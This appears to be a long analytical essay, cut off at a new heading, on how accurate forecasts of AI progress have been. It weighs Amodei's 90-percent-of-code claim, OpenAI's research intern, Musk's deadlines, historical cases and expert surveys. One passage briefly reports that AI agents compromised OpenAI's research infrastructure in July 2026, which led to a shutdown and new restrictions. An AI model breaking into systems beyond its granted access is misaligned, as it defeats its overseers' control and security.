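On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that AI might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months. The deadline for 90 percent fell between June and September 2025, and the deadline for essentially all code fell in March 2026.

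Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Since he was talking about employment, many listeners would have assumed he meant code everywhere, and that forecast was badly wrong. After the six months had passed, the technology news site The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code and only 20 to 25 percent of the code that customers actually use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but a separate poll of developers is consistent with it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* describes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which about half the developers said that AI helped with between 10 and 50 percent of their code.

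The more charitable reading is that Amodei's forecast applied only to Anthropic. About seven months after making it, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in effect that it had come true there. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that AI was not yet writing 90 percent of the code even at Anthropic.

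Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more included scripts and experimental code. The company's stricter figure, which was above 80 percent in May 2026, covers only lines merged into production and misses some of Claude's work. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Individual engineers passed 90 percent sooner. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying in January that he had written no code himself for more than two months.

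| Whose code | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments (leaders' estimate) | 90% or more | October 2025 |
| Boris Cherny | 100% | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, lines merged into production | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, code contributions | More than 90% | September 2026 |
| Everyone, all code (Claude's estimate) | About 40% | Late 2025 |
| Everyone, production code (Claude's estimate) | 20–25% | Late 2025 |

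As a forecast about Anthropic, Amodei's prediction was early by between a month and a year. That is a fairly small error given where the company started. Before it released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of its merged code was in the low single digits. A cautious colleague who started from 3 percent in March 2025 and expected the share to double every six months would have forecast 24 percent for September 2026, and 90 percent only in the second half of 2027. That forecast would have been about a year late, an error about as large as Amodei's on the strictest count.

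A share of code is also an easy target to hit. An engineer who writes 100 lines a day and gets an AI to add 900 more has reached 90 percent without typing any less. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so a tenth of the new total would still be more than they used to write. Redwood Research guessed that reaching 90 percent would make the engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value and because staff may use Claude for everything to learn what it can do. A more direct measure of Claude's role in the work is much lower. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the 26 percent figure in September 2026, the same month for which Anthropic put Claude's share of the code above 90 percent.

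When Amodei made the forecast in March 2025, he also said in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and how to design it. People who remember the forecast as "AI will replace programmers by September" are judging him on a claim he didn't make.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's best-known deadlines are a cleaner test because they plainly concerned the company's own work. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, in the wording of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, called the first an "intern-level research assistant".

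On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. This matters because people had understood the goal differently. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. That description is secondhand and comes from a minor website, but working "autonomously" is a very different standard from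 working "under human direction", and OpenAI's results fit the second one better. Over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

None of this shows that OpenAI missed its goal, because human interns need supervision too. Before the deadline, Noam Brown told The Information that for most tasks he would pick OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern. Brown is a senior researcher at OpenAI, though, and was answering a reporter who had asked whether the company was making progress towards its goal.

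On a reasonable reading, OpenAI named a date about ten months ahead for a difficult project and met it. Very few of the students and clinical investigators met their own dates, though their work was much easier. But a company, unlike a student finishing a thesis, can decide after the fact whether it has met its goal, which here depends on what counts as an intern.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, said in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compares the two statements and concludes that Musk pushed the date back two years without saying so.

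The forecasts differ slightly. The later one leaves out physical work but requires AI to beat people at every digital task, which "smarter" might not require. Still, Marcus is right about the pattern, since the promised date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away more than two years later.

The first forecast failed. Marcus had set ten challenges for AI, some that ordinary people could meet and others that only exceptional people could, and predicted that no single system would meet more than four by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores such claims, rates his prediction correct and says AI met perhaps one. In September 2026 Marcus put the number at roughly zero, and he listed writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize among the things the smartest people can still do better. One such task is enough to show that AI can't yet do everything digital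 better than people can.

Marcus has underestimated AI progress, however. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of progress in mathematics that AI soon made, and that Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In parts of mathematics, Musk's forecast for 2025 looks at most a year or so early.

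### Models that came out late

Companies also miss their release dates, for different reasons. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone could download and run. Altman first moved it from June to later in the summer, saying the researchers had come up with something that needed more time. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August.

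Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for much longer, roughly six months just before ChatGPT came out. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company waited because it wasn't sure the model was safe or that it wanted to start a race. By his account the model was ready, so the delay didn't come from misjudging how long it would take to build and isn't evidence for or against the planning fallacy.

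GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI held the model back on safety grounds, but alignment was also part of the development work, and it evidently went worse than planned. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

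People who want to know when they can use a model should count all of these delays, just as the curriculum committee should have counted illnesses and divorces. But a study of how well engineers judge their own work should leave out the six months that Anthropic chose to wait. Chosen delays are hard to separate from technical ones because companies announce the reasons themselves, and it sounds better to cite safety testing than to admit that a model doesn't work yet.

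A safety delay to one model also needn't hold up the whole company. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it put new security restrictions on its Astra models. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power going to Astra fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of that computing power, and OpenAI still announced its research intern on time.

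### Sincere mistakes and deliberate ones

Leaders who miss a deadline they set may have been unlucky, may have made an honest mistake such as the planning fallacy, or may never have believed the date. In a 2009 article on large infrastructure projects, Bent Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo call the last two explanations delusion and deception. Deception, also called strategic misrepresentation, means deliberately understating the time or cost to get a project approved, because a bridge with a realistic budget might lose out to one with an understated budget.

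Deliberate exaggeration and sincere optimism can produce the same public record. Suppose one founder privately expects a product in 18 months but tells investors six, while another tells them six and believes it. If both products take 18 months, both founders have missed their deadlines by a year. Exaggeration and optimism would also both make forecasts too early every time, so a long string of missed deadlines doesn't prove that anyone lied.

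Marcus argues that Musk's forecasts miss in whichever direction drives up the stock price, and that reporters who would question a politician's motives just repeat what a chief executive says. The complaint about reporters seems fair. The argument about motive is weaker, because many of the students Buehler and colleagues studied were also sure of dates they then missed, and they had no such financial incentive. Musk's incentives are a good reason to discount his dates, but they can't show whether he believes them.

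Private forecasts would be the best evidence of whether leaders believe their own deadlines. If a company's internal plans assumed a product in 2028 while its chief executive was promising it for 2026, the promise would be hard to explain as a sincere mistake. Such plans rarely become public, and the closest substitute is a securities filing, since companies can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic said in its filing that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This suggests that Amodei isn't optimistic only in public. However, the company was about to sell shares, and the filing was partly meant to attract buyers.

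Comparing what a leader tells different audiences can also help show whether a forecast is meant only to impress. In March 2025 Anthropic formally told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI timeline from an AI company. In the same month, Amodei told about 500 people at the Council on Foreign Relations that such models might take two, three or "maybe four years", and that he was 70 or 80 percent confident. He said people might laugh at him for ten years if he was wrong. Someone trying only to impress would probably have given both audiences the earlier date, although the firmer forecast did go to the people who could change policy.

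Bets can also help test whether a forecaster is sincere. Marcus says that he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. That counts slightly against Musk's sincerity, but a million dollars is almost nothing to him, and a public bet would give his critic publicity. A willingness to bet is more informative. The programmer Victor Taelin announced that he would bet up to 100,000 dollars that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The scorecard marks the forecast false. If he meant the offer, he was risking his own money on a mistaken forecast about his own project, which looks much more like delusion than deception.

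AI companies have also committed very large sums to computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly 800 billion dollars, about six times the 131 billion it had on hand. OpenAI announced its research intern goal together with a plan to spend 1.4 trillion dollars. A pretense on that scale would be very expensive, so total cynicism is unlikely. But the commitments show only that the companies expect AI to earn a great deal over many years, not that they believe any particular date. They also give leaders a new reason for strategic misrepresentation, because a company that has promised to spend more than it has must keep persuading people to lend or invest.

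Altman's revisions are a small piece of evidence against the view that leaders always promise too much. He said in an interview that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short-term path to superintelligence, but that now it might happen. If that is true, his earlier timeline may prove too long. Marcus criticizes the interview, pointing out that thirteen months earlier Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could.

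### Six months, or six to 18

Todd looked back over 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while most others had expected too little. He suggests that, as a rule of thumb, expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

Todd doesn't say how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. The simplest way is to multiply the time leaders predict by between one and three.

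| Forecast | Announced wait | Actual wait | Three times the announced wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code, if he meant Anthropic | 3–6 months | 7–18 months | 9–18 months |
| OpenAI: research intern | About 11 months | About 10 months, by its own definition | About 33 months |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | About 20 months | Over 31 months and still waiting | About 60 months |

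All three cases fit the rule, or at least don't yet contradict it. Amodei's barely fits, and only if his forecast is taken as six months rather than three. If he meant code everywhere, there is no good figure for late 2026, though the surveys from a year earlier suggest that this took longer. Musk's forecast will fit until about April 2029.

A rule this hard to break isn't very useful. Applied to Anthropic's official forecast from March 2025, it gives a date for powerful AI anywhere between late 2026 and about 2031. If leaders' dates instead slip by up to a year, however far ahead they are, Anthropic's forecast should come true by early 2028, and Musk's 2024 forecast will break the rule unless AI becomes smarter than everyone by the end of December 2026, a few weeks from now. There are too few cases to choose between the two versions, but Amodei's later description of his own record is closer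 to the second. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is reasonable for a forecast made five years ahead, but large for something promised in three to six months.

Todd also wrote the rule after seeing most of the results, and those results come from a period when AI was improving unusually fast. He thinks his own forecasts were too slow partly because he wasn't sure the faster trend would last. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same leaders' promises might have taken three or four times as long to fulfill.

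Musk's forecasts about driverless cars, which Marcus mentions, show how badly the rule of tripling the predicted wait can fail in a slower field. In January 2016, Musk said that in about two years a Tesla in New York would be able to drive itself to its owner in Los Angeles. Tripling that wait gives January 2022, and no Tesla could do it then.

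## Why people close to the work are sometimes late

The heads of AI companies have mostly promised too much too soon, but people who work closely on a technology have also predicted that success would take longer than it did. If their closeness to the work causes this error, something about the work must make success look further away than it is.

### What practitioners see

An engineer sees the failed runs that a laboratory doesn't publish. This gives the engineer an accurate picture of the system today, but it can be a poor guide to next year, because a fairly small improvement can turn a system that seems hopeless into one that usually works. Suppose a task has ten steps and a system gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It completes the whole task about 11 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time.

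Practitioners may also judge future difficulty by today's tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that when heads of AI laboratories called AGI decades away, they were estimating how long it would take to build with the tools and knowledge they already had. He asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could reproduce in a week a neural network result that had once been hard for the whole research community. The most common answer was five. He also pointed out that leading researchers won't notice this improvement in their own work, because employers pay them to do whatever is still hard.

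Researchers also know their own route to a goal much better than anyone else's. They can list its obstacles, but may know a rival's approach only from papers that are already out of date. Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most researchers have only average knowledge. A researcher who can't see how to solve a problem has learned something about one route, but the field may need only one of several routes to work.

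Yudkowsky doubted that most long forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was confident that programs wouldn't reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60 percent of these right.

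Yudkowsky noted that a program had reached about 70 percent within months. But programs didn't pass 80 percent until the middle of 2019, so the forecast seems to have been right. The panel's members may have hesitated because they knew how little they could rule out. That is a good quality in a forecaster, but it is hard to reconcile with their confidence about AGI.

### Slow gains that multiply

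Suppose an AI system scores 2 percent on a benchmark one year, 4 percent the next and 8 percent the year after. A researcher who extends the latest annual gain of 4 points in a straight line will expect the score to reach 50 percent in ten and a half years. But the score has doubled each year, and if that continues, it will pass 50 percent in less than three years.

A score can't double forever, because it can't exceed 100 percent. It is more sensible to forecast by doubling the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In this example the odds were 2 to 98, then 4 to 96, then 8 to 92, so they slightly more than doubled each year.

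| Years after the 8% score | Straight line | Score doubles | Odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 24% | Impossible | 58% |
| 7 | 36% | Impossible | 92% |

If the odds keep doubling, the score will reach 50 percent after about three and a half years, and the straight-line forecast will be seven years late. But a forecaster who assumes that the score itself doubles will expect 90 percent after three and a half years, when it will take almost seven. That forecast is too early because the last questions are often the hardest, and Bar-Hillel criticized forecasts in machine translation for much the same reason.

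The straight line is also a defensible guess. On a test of 100 questions, these scores are two, four and eight right answers, and luck could account for much of the difference. Someone who has seen many promising results disappear has reason to wait for more data, but by the time the trend is obvious, most of the time it takes to reach high scores may have passed.

People are bad at this kind of extrapolation even when no luck is involved. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. Often two-thirds of them gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing processes helped. If the same holds for AI, working in a fast-growing field won't correct researchers' underestimates.

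Some evidence suggests that AI researchers underuse what they know about acceleration. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 60 percent of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17 percent said the first half. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Extending those estimates at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level, which should be too long if progress is accelerating. Yet respondents' combined forecast for HLMI was 24 years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because HLMI covers every task and a research area covers only some, so the extra years may be a sensible allowance for the slowest areas.

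Forecasts of progress on actual benchmarks have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a combined forecast for 2025 that was about right.

### Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939

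Yudkowsky supported his argument with two cases of pessimistic forecasts by people who were as close to the problem as anyone. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Wright's forecast comes from a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was recalling a private remark seven years later, at a dinner in his honor, where a modest story suited the occasion. In a biography that Orville authorized, Wilbur says instead that people wouldn't fly for a thousand years. He was probably discouraged, whichever number he used.

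That summer at Kitty Hawk, the brothers' glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. In the autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings in it, and their 1902 glider flew well. Wilbur may just have been complaining, but if he meant his forecast seriously, he based it on a failure he would soon fix with a tool he didn't yet have. That would fit the explanations about failures and tools very well.

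Leo Szilard, another physicist, told the story about Fermi about two decades later. Szilard thought a chain reaction was likely enough that the research should be kept secret, and he and Isidor Rabi wanted Fermi to take the danger seriously. Fermi called it a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if it means they may die of it.

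Fermi gave a probability that something was possible, not a date, so this wasn't strictly a late forecast. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years off. That would have been a late forecast, but Yudkowsky admits he didn't keep the source.

Yudkowsky had defended Fermi's 10 percent estimate in an earlier post, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. Readers had persuaded him that every route to a nuclear weapon may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. If the Earth had contained much less of it, a bomb might have been almost impossible to build without particle accelerators. So Fermi may have been right to think the odds were poor, although Yudkowsky couldn't see why he chose 10 percent rather than 2 or 50.

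### What the famous cases can show

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same two cases in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, along with Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". In a reply published that year, Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, agreed that experts can be badly wrong about which developments are far off, but thought these cases supported the point less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky implied.

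Aird argued that Fermi may not have made a mistake. Events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, and only a larger set of Fermi's forecasts could show whether he gave such numbers too freely. Wright made his remark in private, and only once in years of work, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power provoked Szilard into thinking about the problem, which led him to the idea of a chain reaction, so it was less of a coincidence that the idea came so soon afterwards. Rutherford may also have played down atomic power on purpose, to avoid drawing attention to it.

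If a single dismissive speech was enough to start Szilard on the solution, atomic power was closer than Rutherford said, so his forecast was still wrong. But Rutherford's possible motive matters, because if he didn't believe the forecast, it isn't evidence of how closeness to the work affects belief.

Aird's most important objection is that nobody chose these cases at random. Suppose experts have made 1,000 forecasts about future inventions. If 1 percent were badly late, a writer could find ten good stories, and if 99 percent were, there would be 990. A book needs only three or four, so we can learn from the stories that such errors happen, but almost nothing about how often.

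The examples of flight and nuclear weapons are still useful for a narrower purpose. Both would probably be on a list of the hundred most important inventions in history. Two surprises in a hundred would be enough reason to prepare for a third, which is mainly what Ord and Yudkowsky wanted people to do, but not enough to show that experts are usually late.

Looking back from the date of an invention also makes good forecasters look bad. Suppose a company drills one well a year, and each well has a 1 in 20 chance of striking oil. A geologist who knows this will say every year that the average wait is 20 years, including the year before the company strikes oil. If someone later collects forecasts made just before big discoveries, hers will seem absurdly late, even though she made no mistake. People who quote Wright's 1901 forecast because he flew in 1903 are selecting forecasts in the same way.

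Yudkowsky wrote that people said powered flight was decades away both when it was and when it was about to happen. He argued that a goal feels equally distant to someone who can't see how to reach it, whether it is fifty years off or two. If so, a researcher's forecast of fifty years is weak evidence that the wait will be long, but it isn't evidence that the wait will be short.

### Ten years for computer Go

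A 2014 AI forecast is better documented than either of these, because a reporter wrote it down before anyone knew the result. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in May 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years" for a machine to beat a top professional without a handicap, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

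His estimate of ten years was reasonable on the record he had. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Programs needed nine extra stones to beat a professional in 2008, but only four by 2012. Crazy Stone still needed four when it beat a professional in 2014. Programs had gained five stones in six years, and at that average rate they would have needed about five more years to gain the other four. Because they had gained nothing in the last two years, it made sense to allow more time than that.

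AlphaGo broke the trend by using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. It combined them with a kind of tree search that Coulom had helped invent, so he knew part of the winning method better than almost anyone. The part he was missing came from neural network researchers. His case is a better fit than Wright's for the idea that experts underrate other people's approaches, since Wright overcame his obstacle himself.

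Even so, it is a single, hesitant answer. Suppose Coulom meant that there was an even chance of success within ten years, and that the chance was the same every year. That implies about a 13 percent chance of success within two years, so a well-calibrated forecaster making predictions like this would miss by eight years fairly often.

### The costs of solar and wind power

Forecasts of energy costs are a much better test, because researchers have collected many of them and compared them with what happened. In a 2021 paper, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with forecasts from simple statistical models that extended past trends. For costs in 2019, the models' median forecasts were closer to the truth than the experts', and their ranges contained the real cost more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the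 technologies.

Projections of the cost of solar power greatly underestimated how fast it would fall. In 2022, Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models of energy and the economy. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year, and none was as high as 6 percent. The actual fall was about 15 percent a year. At the average projected rate, solar power that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 ten years later, but it actually cost about $20. These projections came from energy modelers, though, not from the engineers who design solar panels.

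Wind power allows a more direct test of experts. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 wind experts, who typically expected the cost of onshore wind electricity to fall by 24 percent by 2030 and 35 percent by 2050. Their 2021 follow-up found that costs had fallen far more in five years than the experts had predicted. Experts in the new survey expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the first group had forecast. They had conceded a large error, though the new figure is also a forecast.

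Closeness to the work may not have caused these errors. Wiser and colleagues had identified 22 of the first 163 respondents as leading experts, and this group, who presumably knew the most, expected larger cost reductions than the others did and so were less late. Meng and colleagues suggest that the energy sector changed because of government policies and market forces, which a specialist in wind turbines had no particular ability to foresee. An AI researcher may likewise have no particular ability to predict how much investors will spend on computing power.

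Straight-line thinking could also have contributed, since costs that fall by a steady percentage are another case of repeated multiplication. But the statistical models accounted for this and still underestimated how far costs would fall, so straight-line thinking can't have been the whole problem.

### AI researchers on their own jobs

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers when machines would be able to do their job, and it gives the median answers in two forms. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50 percent, and others estimated the chance within a fixed number of years.

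| What machines could do better and more cheaply | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% |
| One of the last jobs to go, chosen by the respondent | 100 | 0% |
| All jobs | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |

AI researchers expected their own job to be automated at least twenty years after the other three jobs they were asked about. They also expected this to happen ten years after high-level machine intelligence, which is inconsistent because a machine that does every task better than people can also do AI research. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have given consistent answers.

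The pattern held across regions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which combines both forms of the question differently, breaks the 2016 answers down by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. AI research came last of the four jobs in each region, at 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers again predicted that their own job would be the last of the four to be automated, and later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues found that in the 2023 version that asked for years, people skipped the question about AI researchers more than any other, with about one in ten of those who saw it leaving it blank. When respondents could name any job they thought would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, followed by science with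 77 and healthcare with 56.

Researchers may expect their own job to be automated late because they know how much it involves. They know that running an experiment is easier than deciding which one to run, but they may picture a truck driver as someone who just steers. A driver might also think of securing a load, finding a delivery entrance or dealing with a breakdown. Pride is another possible explanation, and the researchers could also be right that their work is harder to automate. A survey could separate these explanations by asking truck drivers and surgeons about the same jobs. If every group expected its own job to be automated last, AI research would be unlikely to be a special case.

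The order of the questions makes the result harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, followed by a job that respondents chose themselves. AI researcher was always fourth, which may have led respondents to give it a later date. Position can't explain everything, because retail salesperson came after surgeon and got a much earlier date.

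The order probably matters more for the final question, about all jobs. Someone who has just written 50 years for AI research and 100 for another job can hardly write 40 for all of them. In 2023, people who went through the list of jobs gave an even chance of automating all of them by 2116, while people who got the HLMI question gave 2047. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two possible reasons: the list of jobs, and the fact that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the organizers changed the order and flow of some questions that year, but the gap remained.

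Even the way a question is asked can double the forecast time to a milestone. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away. Anyone estimating how many years late researchers are needs to specify which question the researchers answered.

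Researchers soon decided they had been too cautious about their own work. Among respondents asked to give a number of years, the forecast date for automating AI research moved about 22 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, compared with 6 years for surgeons and almost none for truck drivers. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. OpenAI's research intern also suggests that the 2016 estimate of 50 years was too long, although machines can't yet do the whole job.

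One forecast about mathematics already looks much too late. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without more input from people. Their estimate was after HLMI, which means later than 2047. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Unless people helped too much for it to count, the estimate was more than twenty years too late, even though many of the researchers understand this kind of work well.

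### The certainty trough

*Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, gives a different account of how closeness to the work affects belief. MacKenzie found that the people who produced knowledge about missile accuracy were quite uncertain about it, because they knew how the tests worked and what could go wrong with them. People one step away, such as managers who relied on the results and were committed to the program, were much more certain. People further out, who distrusted the program or supported a rival technology, were uncertain again. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips at the middle group, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

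The trough predicts wider ranges for people close to the work, but not later dates. Suppose a researcher and a manager both see an even chance that a particular machine will exist by 2040. The manager is 80 percent sure that it will arrive between 2036 and 2044, while the researcher's 80 percent range runs from 2029 to 2065. Forecasts are usually judged early or late by their median, which is 2040 for both, so the two are equally early or late.

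The manager and the researcher will give very different answers if someone asks the question another way. If asked for the year by which they are 90 percent sure the machine will exist, the manager will say 2044 and the researcher 2065. If asked for the earliest year they take seriously, the researcher will name one seven years before the manager's. A researcher who states only dates they feel sure of will therefore seem late, even though they don't expect slower progress than the manager does.

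MacKenzie's pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modelers and argued in 2005 that some were too attached to their models to see weaknesses that scientists who worked with observations saw more easily. Jørgensen's software professionals also gave ranges that were much too narrow, even though they knew the work well.

AI researchers are also hard to place on MacKenzie's graph. They produce knowledge about how current systems work, but hardly any of them study when future systems will arrive. In 2023, only 7.6 percent of the survey's respondents said they had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. On that question, most of them may be one step away from the work, where MacKenzie would expect people to be too sure of themselves. There is a hint of this in the 2016 survey, where respondents' forecasts differed enormously but more than half thought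 they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

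## Forecasts of AI compared by distance from the work

MacKenzie ordered people by their distance from the work of missile testing. Researchers can now attempt something similar for AI, because they have asked specialists, generalists and ordinary people some of the same questions, and the outcomes of several are now known.

The obvious order puts staff at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, closest to the work. Academic AI researchers come next, followed by specialists in neighboring subjects such as economics and AI policy, then superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and finally the public. If closeness makes people expect advances in AI too soon, lab staff should have predicted the most advances that failed to arrive on time. If it makes them too cautious, people further away should have been more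 accurate when progress was fast.

### Who counts as close

Working for an AI company is a poor measure of closeness to the work. Most employees don't spend their time trying to get as much as possible out of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They may be designing data centers, selling subscriptions or improving one stage of training. An independent programmer who runs agents all day could easily know more about what agents can do, and is often freer to let them make mistakes, since a company has secrets and servers to protect. A few people inside the labs do work on agents, with models that nobody outside can use, and they know more than everyone else. But a survey that records only the employer will average their forecasts with those of all their colleagues.

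Academics are just as mixed. A researcher who publishes on tumor detection at a leading AI conference may know no more than a well-read journalist about when machines will prove theorems.

People can also know a task well without knowing the machines that may take it over. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks this was probably true then, but he had also suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville, whose knowledge of forecasting hadn't enabled him to predict how soon a machine could do it, has dropped his suspicion.

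Researchers also draw the boundaries between groups in different places. None of the scored forecasts below comes from lab staff alone, so the best evidence doesn't isolate the people who should show the effects of closeness most strongly. Their forecasts might not have differed much from those of other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, although "industry" includes many people outside the leading labs.

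### Forecasts that have come due

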